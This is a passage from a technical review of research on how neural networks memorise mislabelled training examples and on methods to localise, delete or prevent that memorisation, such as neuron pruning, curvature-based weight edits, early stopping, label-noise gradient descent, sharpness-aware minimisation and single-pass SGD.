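In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) fit a new linear classifier to a network's hidden activations and compare its accuracy with that of the network's own last layer. They attribute one example of epoch-wise double descent both to hidden activations that had become less useful and to a last layer that was poorly matched to them.

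Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiments had suggested that memorisation happens in the earlier layers. This need not contradict Umar and colleagues' results, because Umar and colleagues compared test images, while Feldman and Zhang measured the memorisation of training images. A network can move a mislabelled training image towards its wrong class in the hidden layers without moving most new images. The separation that Kubo and colleagues measured between correctly labelled and mislabelled training images is consistent with this.

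## Finding and removing the memorising part of a trained network

Measurements of activations show which layers treat mislabelled images differently, but not which weights are responsible. In the theoretical models, the definition of the data specifies the signal direction v, and the noise component is everything perpendicular to it. Photographs and text have no such predefined direction, so researchers guess which part of a network memorises, delete it and check what the rest predicts.

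Deleting z from a linear classifier leaves the weights a·v, which for positive a give every input its true label, including the training examples with flipped labels. The classifier then treats mislabelled training examples like new inputs, and a successful deletion in a network should have the same effect. The edited network should return a recorded wrong label only as often as it would make that particular mistake on a new input. It should also predict the example's true label about as often as it does for new inputs, without becoming less accurate on new inputs. No longer returning the wrong labels is weak evidence of success by itself, since setting all the weights to zero would achieve that too.

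### Modular arithmetic with wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network on a task with a known exact solution. The network receives two whole numbers i and j from 0 to 96 and must give their sum modulo 97, the remainder after division by 97. For 60 and 50, the answer is 13. They trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs and gave 35 per cent of the training pairs, about 1,650, a random answer. The network had 500 hidden neurons, each squaring the weighted sum of its inputs, and one output score for each possible answer.

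Without weight decay, the trained network returned the recorded answer for nearly every training pair, right or wrong, and the correct answer for nearly every new pair. Many of its neurons had periodic weights. An ideal neuron of this kind has the input weights cos(θi + α) and cos(θj + β), and its output weight for answer c is cos(θc + α + β). Here θ is 2π/97 times a whole number, the neuron's frequency. Squaring the sum of the two input weights produces the term

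2·cos(θi + α)·cos(θj + β) = cos(θ(i+j) + α + β) + cos(θ(i−j) + α − β)

Multiplying the first cosine on the right by the output weight gives ½·cos(θ(i+j−c)) and another term that still depends on α and β. These angles vary randomly between neurons, so the terms that contain them largely cancel when the network sums over many neurons. The ½·cos(θ(i+j−c)) terms all reach their maximum at the correct answer, where i + j − c is a multiple of 97, so many neurons together can add even though no single neuron can.

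Doshi and colleagues sorted the neurons by breaking each one's weights down into frequencies and computing the inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the frequencies' strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It is 1/97 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 as one dominates. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time.

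- When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network lost the wrong answers but stayed accurate on new pairs and on correctly labelled training pairs. Its accuracy on the whole training set fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 65 per cent, the share of correct labels.
- When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on new pairs fell, while the network kept returning the wrong answers it had memorised.

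Weight decay had much the same effect as deleting the less periodic neurons. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. At 15, it memorised none and gave the true sum for the mislabelled pairs, and almost all its neurons were periodic. Both the true sum and the wrong label for a mislabelled pair had high output scores in these networks and in the one trained without weight decay. The wrong label scored higher without weight decay, the two scored about the same at 5, and the true sum scored far higher at 15. Deleting periodic neurons from the network trained at 5 made it return more of the wrong labels, because less of the rule remained to outweigh them. At 20, the network learned the rule, but its weights then kept shrinking until its accuracy fell to chance.

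The functions of the two groups of neurons overlap somewhat. In the network trained without weight decay, the less periodic neurons also cancel some of the leftover cosine terms from the periodic ones. This hardly changes which answer has the highest score, but it affects the test loss. Deleting the less periodic neurons therefore removes a small part of the computation that implements the rule, along with the wrong answers.

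### Filtering each neuron

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised the share of wrong answers to as much as 80 per cent, using sums modulo 113 and ordinary ReLU neurons. The rule is easier to recover from such data than the percentage suggests, because the right answer is still by far the most common one for each true sum. At 80 per cent, about 11 of the roughly 56 training pairs with a given true sum have the right answer, and the other 45 are spread over 112 wrong ones.

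Liu and Lu filtered each neuron instead of deleting whole neurons. They found the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights, kept that frequency in both its input and output weights, and discarded the rest. Even with 80 per cent of labels wrong, a network built from the kept parts was almost perfect on new sums, while the unfiltered network predicted badly. A network built from the discarded parts largely kept the ability to fit wrong answers but was of little use for new sums. Each neuron's weights are exactly the sum of the two parts, as in w = a·v + z, but the outputs of the two networks do not add up to the original output because the neurons are not linear.

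Deleting whole neurons helped much less here, especially when many labels were wrong. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across neurons that also memorise. Doshi and colleagues had found a cleaner division between neurons that carry the rule and neurons that memorise, but they used a different activation, a different loss and fewer wrong labels.

Liu and Lu also replaced the activation max(0, s) with max(0, −s) after training. The network remained at least as accurate on new sums but returned fewer of the wrong answers from its training data. The two functions equal |s|/2 + s/2 and |s|/2 − s/2, so the swap reverses only the contribution of s/2. That contribution is a number that depends only on i plus one that depends only on j, and no set of scores of this form can give the right sum modulo 113 for every pair. The swap therefore disturbs the precise fit to individual examples more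 than it disturbs the rule.

In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent. Recall of the memorised wrong answers fell from 100 to 36.8 per cent, so this removed only part of the memorisation.

All these filters rely on knowing that the solution is periodic. For multiplication modulo 113, where the weights have no such simple pattern, ranking neurons by periodicity did not noticeably improve results. Ranking them by the largest contribution each could make to an output did help, and this requires no knowledge of the rule.

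### Layers or neurons

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested the common guess that image networks memorise in their last few layers. It used three image collections, usually with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and first compared the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled images during training. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth produced a gradient about as large as that from all the other images together, and in nearly the opposite direction, much as flipped examples oppose the signal component in a linear classifier. No layer stood out as the place where the network stores the mislabelled images.

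Next they reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the memorised labels, even when the weights came from an epoch when the network fitted fewer than 20 per cent of those labels. The layers that mattered most for the memorised labels varied with the network and the data, and were usually also important for correctly labelled images.

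They then retrained single layers from scratch on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels at some point during retraining, although the new layer was never trained on them. The other layers must already have contained the information about these labels. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that retraining only the final layer leaves memorisation in place.

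Maini and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that memorise labels. For one image at a time, they repeatedly switched off the neuron (or the channel, in a convolutional layer) whose removal would most damage the prediction for that image while doing little harm to predictions for others, until the prediction changed. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removed neurons were scattered over several layers.

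They conclude that a few neurons hold each memorised label. But the number of neurons that must be removed to undo a memorised label also depends on how far its score exceeds the true label's. If the network still has strong evidence for the true label, as in the arithmetic networks, removing a few neurons can switch the output to the true label even when the memorised label is spread over many.

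Their second method, example-tied dropout, creates a separation during training. Some neurons are always active, while each training example also has a small set of its own that is active only when the network trains on that example. After training, Maini and colleagues switched off all the example-specific neurons:

| Data | Wrong labels returned | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
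|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The removal is almost complete. If the network's remaining errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes, it would predict a given wrong label by chance about 1.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, 1.2 per cent on SVHN and 0.1 per cent on MNIST.

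The method also made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify about 9 per cent of its correctly labelled training images. Most of these were unusual or ambiguous, or had been mislabelled in the original data. Making more neurons permanently active reduced these errors, but the network then retained more of the wrong labels. Because the method fixes in advance where labels are memorised, it does not show where ordinary training stores them.

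### Separating weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to split the weights of networks that had already finished ordinary training. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. It can be high for a single memorised example, because a small change to the weights may destroy the memory. But different memorised examples depend on different directions. A direction that matters for only one image in a million has almost no curvature when averaged over all images, whereas a direction that many images share has a lot. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the directions with low average curvature.

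Computing the full curvature of a large network is impractical, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W it takes two sets of directions:

1. the directions vⱼ in which the inputs to W vary, with strengths μⱼ;
2. the directions uᵢ in which the gradients at the output of W vary, with strengths λᵢ.

The matrix is then an exact sum of pieces Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ is a number computed from W, and the approximate curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues keep just enough of the highest-curvature pieces to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They can split the matrix without labels, but to choose which layers to edit they needed examples that they knew the network had memorised.

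Editing the first and last blocks of an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10 per cent random labels cut the share of wrong training labels it reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The network gave 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images their true label, up from 10.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. It therefore classified the mislabelled images almost as it did new ones. With 1,000 classes, though, it would match the wrong labels by chance only about 0.03 per cent of the time, so some memorised labels remained. The same kind of network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2 per cent on new images, so the edit closed a little under half of the gap.

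In networks trained with more weight decay, memorised images differed more clearly from other images in how strongly they activated the high- and low-curvature directions. So weight decay may make the memorising part of a network easier to separate from the rest, even when it does not prevent memorisation.

Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, to stop it from reciting passages of its training text word for word. Here the memorised material is real text instead of wrong labels, and the side effects were larger:

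| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent of its original value, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds of fact hardly changed.

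Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model memorised individual sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, because low average curvature shows only that a direction matters little for most inputs. They also warn that memorised text may return after further training.

### Different deletions can undo the same label

A successful deletion does not identify a unique memorising part. The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1.8, 2.4), gives the mislabelled cat at (1, 0.6, −0.8) a score of −1. Deleting the third weight raises the score to 0.92 and deleting the second raises it to 0.08, so either deletion restores the label "cat". The true noise component consists of both weights. If the input noise always has length 1, the classifier without its third weight classifies every new animal correctly, but the classifier without its second weight still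 misclassifies a cat at (1, 0, −1).

The image transformer shows the same ambiguity. Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit based on the singular value decomposition, which ranks the pieces of a weight matrix by size alone. Like the curvature edit, it left 3.5 per cent of the wrong labels, but it restored fewer true labels (58.9 per cent) and barely improved accuracy on new images. On the language model, the two edits performed about equally well.

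An edit can repair a network's predictions without removing its original memories. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) briefly train a finished network on new, deliberately mislabelled images, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the finished network's weights. They report that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to label noise, and they interpret the weight change as the direction in which the network stores corruption. In the linear data model, however, training on flipped labels weakens the signal component and adds the input noise of the new examples. Subtracting that change strengthens the signal and leaves the old noise component almost untouched, so the recovered accuracy might come from a stronger signal.

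Some networks rely on the rule they have learned to produce memorised labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5 per cent wrong answers. For a mislabelled sum, they could read the correct first digit from an intermediate layer about half the time, although the output was almost always the memorised wrong digit. Other transformers answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. Erasing the mentor's identity from the activations also made the memorised wrong answers less likely, although a network could in principle store those answers without using the mentor's identity. An edit that targets everything a memorised answer depends on would therefore damage the reasoning too.

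### Rare facts and natural text

Forgetting a wrong label improves a network's accuracy, because the general patterns it has learned can supply the true label. Those patterns can't supply a rare fact, such as who runs a company, once the network has forgotten it. The same is true of the labels of some unusual images in the long tail, which partly explains why example-tied dropout also makes a network forget some correctly labelled images.

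Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared how easily two kinds of memorised text could be removed from a model. They trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 items repeated 128 times each, which were either ordinary stories or stories with strings of random tokens attached. Deleting the neurons that seemed to store the random strings did less damage to the model's general ability than deleting those that seemed to store the repeated ordinary stories. With one method of choosing the neurons, the random strings were easy to remove, but the repeated ordinary stories largely remained. Random strings resemble wrong labels in that nothing else in the data helps to predict them, whereas an ordinary story shares its grammar and vocabulary with the others.

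## Training methods that limit the noise component

Deleting the part of a trained network that memorises wrong labels often damages what the network has learned. The alternative is to change the training so that the noise component stays small or the signal component grows large enough to outweigh it.

### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the noise component unfinished, so it helps if the signal component grows first.

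Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that stopping training early can keep a network from fitting wrong labels in the two-patch model of convolutional networks, when n·SNR² is a sufficiently large constant. The signal coefficient can then grow faster than any noise coefficient, because many examples contribute to it. A correctly labelled example's margin is roughly the sum of the two coefficients, averaged over the filters, while a flipped example's margin is its noise coefficient minus the signal coefficient. As long as the signal coefficient is larger, the network therefore fits every correct label and predicts the true label of every flipped example. If training stops at that point, the clean test error is at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for a constant C. The flipped examples also have a higher loss than all the others, so sorting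 the examples by loss could identify the wrong labels.

If training continues, the correctly labelled examples lose influence as their margins grow, while the flipped examples keep their influence. The noise coefficients of the flipped examples rise until many exceed the signal coefficient. Han and colleagues prove that the clean test error is then at least p/2 if both classes have flip probability p.

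This lower bound depends on an unusual choice of test inputs. Each one contains the noise patch of a random training example, with fresh noise added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real images. A share p of the test inputs therefore contains the noise of a flipped example, and the memorised label is wrong for half of these. For inputs with entirely new noise, a constant n·SNR² puts SNR² far above the usual threshold for benign overfitting, 1/√(nd). The fully trained network would probably predict such inputs well, and stopping early would help little.

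In an experiment on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, a standard image network also went through two phases, with its accuracy on the flipped training labels first falling and then rising to 100 per cent. Since the best stopping time depends on unknown properties of the data, Han and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out data peaks.

### When training to the end is better

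*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* gives the exact conditions under which early stopping helps in kernel regression trained by gradient flow on the squared error. The inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, the true label is the sign of a linear function, and the number of training examples n grows in proportion to the input dimension d. A randomly chosen fraction of the labels is replaced by coin tosses, so the flip rate p is half that fraction.

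The kernel is a fixed smooth function κ of u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, which is 1 for an input paired with itself and close to 0 for two different inputs. Two numbers then determine the outcome:

- A = κ′(0), the strength of the kernel's linear part, which connects different inputs and can learn the rule;
- B = κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0), the strength of its higher-order part, which in effect connects each training input only to itself.

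The higher-order part can store any label, right or wrong, with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. It also reduces how much of each label the linear part has to fit. The fully trained model therefore makes the same predictions on new inputs as linear ridge regression with a penalty of B/A, even though it fits every training label exactly.

The best ridge penalty is the share of the label variance that the linear function cannot explain, divided by the share that it can. The explained share here is 2(1−2p)²/π, so the boundary is

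B/A = π/(2(1−2p)²) − 1

If B/A is at or above this value, test error falls until the model fits every label. If B/A is below it, the linear part fits too much noise towards the end, and stopping early gives a lower error. The boundary depends neither on n/d nor on the size of the starting weights. It rises with the flip rate:

| Flip rate p | B/A needed for training to the end to be best |
|---|---|
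| 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 38 |

A kernel exactly on the boundary, trained to the end, has the lowest test error of any kernel in this family at any stopping time. A kernel with a smaller B/A reaches the same error if an explicit ridge penalty makes up the difference. Early stopping comes close but cannot match this error, because it amounts to a different penalty in each direction of the data.

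The gain from early stopping can be small. For a kernel with B/A = 1.9, it starts to help at a flip rate of about 13 per cent, and the paper's map of the benefit shows gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

Even the best possible error in this family can be high. With 1.5 examples per dimension and 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the paper's formula gives a clean error of about 25 per cent. Interpolation is the best choice in that case, but it is not benign. The larger image networks that performed best after fitting all their wrong labels behave like the kernel on the boundary, but a theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain how training would produce such a balance.

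### Flipping labels afresh at every step

Label-noise gradient descent deliberately flips each training label with probability p at every step, for that step only. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied it in the two-patch model with squared ReLU activation, max(0, s)². In their setting, the original training labels are all correct, and the signal is so weak that SNR² is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

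With this activation, a filter's response to a patch grows at a rate proportional to its current size. When the signal is this weak, the responses to the training examples' noise patches grow fastest. In ordinary gradient descent, these responses soon fit all the labels, after which the examples have little influence on the updates and the signal coefficient stays near its starting size. Huang and colleagues prove that the training loss then goes to zero while the test error is at least 0.24. For label-noise gradient descent, they state that the test error reaches at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) while the training loss stays at a constant level. They require d to be at least of order n², up to logarithms, and p to be below a small constant.

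The flips put a ceiling on the noise coefficients. Suppose an example has margin u with respect to its correct label. A step with the correct label pushes its noise coefficient up with weight 1/(1+eᵘ), and a step with the flipped label pushes it down with weight 1/(1+e^(−u)). The average push is

(1−p)/(1+eᵘ) − p/(1+e^(−u)) = 1/(1+eᵘ) − p

which is zero at u = log((1−p)/p), or 2.2 for p = 0.1. Beyond that margin, the rare flipped steps undo more than the others add.

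Random label flips stall the noise coefficients but not the signal coefficient, although the same pushes drive both. In the paper's main simulation, with p = 0.1 and a margin of 2.2, a step with the correct label raises a noise response by 1.25 per cent and a flipped step lowers it by 11.25 per cent. Over nine correct steps and one flipped step, these percentages add up to zero, but the changes compound and leave only 99.25 per cent of the response. A noise coefficient therefore settles slightly below this margin, where the average push is still positive. The signal coefficient averages over many examples, so the random variation from the flips largely cancels and the positive push keeps it growing.

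This explanation implies slower growth than the theorem does. The leftover push is proportional to the step size η, so the signal should need on the order of 1/η² steps, whereas the theorem gives an order of 1/η. In the proof, the signal grows at a constant fraction of its early rate while the noise stays constant, which is hard to reconcile with the balance above when the steps are tiny. The theorem's time estimate may therefore be too low.

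The simulation used a step size η of 0.5, much larger than the value of about 0.002 that the theorem's condition would require, ignoring constants and logarithms. It had 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions. Ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero, but the resulting network predicted badly. With label flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily.

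Huang and colleagues also trained a 16-layer image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, after adding noise to the images' fine detail. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at each training step raised test accuracy at every noise level, and the gain grew as the images got noisier.

Randomly flipping labels afresh at each training step limits how far the network can rely on any one example's input noise, even though wrong labels in the training data do harm. A wrong label in the data pushes its example in the same wrong direction at every step, so the example's noise coefficient grows until the network has memorised the label. A fresh flip is usually gone at the next step, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise.

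They would not necessarily remove wrong labels already in the data. An example with a fixed wrong label still has that label in a fraction 1 − p of the steps, so on average training favours the wrong label until its margin reaches the same positive ceiling. The theorem does not cover this case.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Each step has two parts:

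1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a fixed distance τ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient again at this worse point, return to the original weights, and update them with the second gradient.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, showed how the method's first step, which moves the weights to raise the loss, delays memorisation in the two-patch model with ordinary ReLU filters and flipped labels. Suppose a filter that favours example i's label responds positively to that example's noise patch ξᵢ. Strengthening this response would lower the loss, so the first step weakens it. With a suitable perturbation radius τ, the response becomes negative. The ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so ξᵢ contributes nothing to the filter's second gradient, and the example's noise coefficient does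 not grow in that filter.

The same move cannot stop the network from learning the signal. The signal patch is μ in one class and −μ in the other, so a filter that does not respond to one responds to the other. Correctly labelled examples of either class increase the signal coefficient, so it can reach a constant size while the noise coefficients remain bounded by a constant.

Chen and colleagues prove that training first with SAM and then with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a small batch of examples at each step) fits all the labels and brings the error on noisy test labels close to p. This requires the signal vector μ to be longer than about σ, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. SGD alone requires μ to be longer than about σ(d/n)^(1/4), the same threshold as for full gradient descent. That threshold grows with the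 dimension d, while the one for SAM hardly does.

The final SGD stage still fits the wrong labels, so they end up in the weights. By then, the signal coefficient is of order 1 instead of order n·SNR². In the earlier table for convolutional networks, when μ has length 5, the signal response is only a quarter of the response to a fresh noise patch. After SAM, it would be about a hundred times the noise response, ignoring constants.

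In simulations with 20 correctly labelled examples and up to 20,000 dimensions, networks trained with SAM predicted well over a wider range of signal lengths than those trained with gradient descent. Larger learning rates widened the range for gradient descent, but less than SAM did.

The evidence from real images is weaker, and none of these experiments added wrong labels. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 76.4 per cent accuracy without SAM. With τ = 0.02, it reached 77.1 per cent when SAM started after a tenth of training and 76.6 per cent when it started after nine tenths. Chen and colleagues take this to show that SAM matters most early on, but an earlier start also meant more steps with SAM. At τ = 0.05, SAM did not improve accuracy at any starting point. On CIFAR-10 images with added pixel noise, SAM raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

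SAM computes two gradients per step, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Huang and colleagues point out that flipping labels adds almost no computation, and that their theorem does not require the signal vector to exceed a fixed length.

### A single pass over the data

A model trained on each example only once never returns to an example to correct its fit. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) show that such a model can predict new data well while fitting its training data worse than a model that always predicts zero. They call this benign misfitting.

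The setting is linear regression with one signal direction, along which inputs have variance V, and d noise directions, each with variance 1. In the main model, every training example has label 1 and the same signal, and the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal. SGD starts from zero weights and takes one step per example, with a large step size η.

A new example's noise vector is at right angles to everything already in the weights, so only the signal component contributes to its prediction. Each step multiplies the signal's remaining error by 1 − ηV and adds a multiple of the example's noise vector to the weights. This addition hardly affects predictions on new inputs, but it pushes the prediction on the example itself far past its label.

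One of their runs has 100 examples, V = 100, d = 50,000 and η = 0.0002. Their formulas give the following values, where survival and contamination mean the same as for linear regression.

| | Survival | Contamination | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum-norm interpolation | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One pass of SGD | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 24 |

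After the first pass, the model's predictions for the training examples range from about 2 to 11, although every label is 1. A second pass with the same step size would make the errors much larger, because each update would multiply the error on the reused example by about −9.

One pass over the training data does not limit the noise component in this run. Contamination is about six times as large as with interpolation, and the test error falls because five times as much of the signal survives. Ranade and Sahai prove that when n is well above d/V² but well below d/V, any weighted sum of the training inputs that predicts well must have a large training error.

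The single pass has the advantage only in regression. Interpolation would classify slightly better here, because its ratio of survival to contamination is higher (4.5 versus 3.9).

Ranade and Sahai also add random errors of variance σ² to the training labels. These errors reach the test error by two routes:

- **Through the noise directions.** Each update writes the label's error into the weights along that example's own noise vector. This adds about σ²·n·d·η² to the test error.
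- **Through the signal direction.** Each label's error also shifts the signal component, and later updates gradually correct the shift. The result is an average over roughly the last 1/(ηV) labels, which adds about σ²·ηV/2.

For the run in the table, the two error terms are about 0.2σ² and 0.01σ². A smaller step size reduces both but leaves more of the signal unlearned at the end of the pass.
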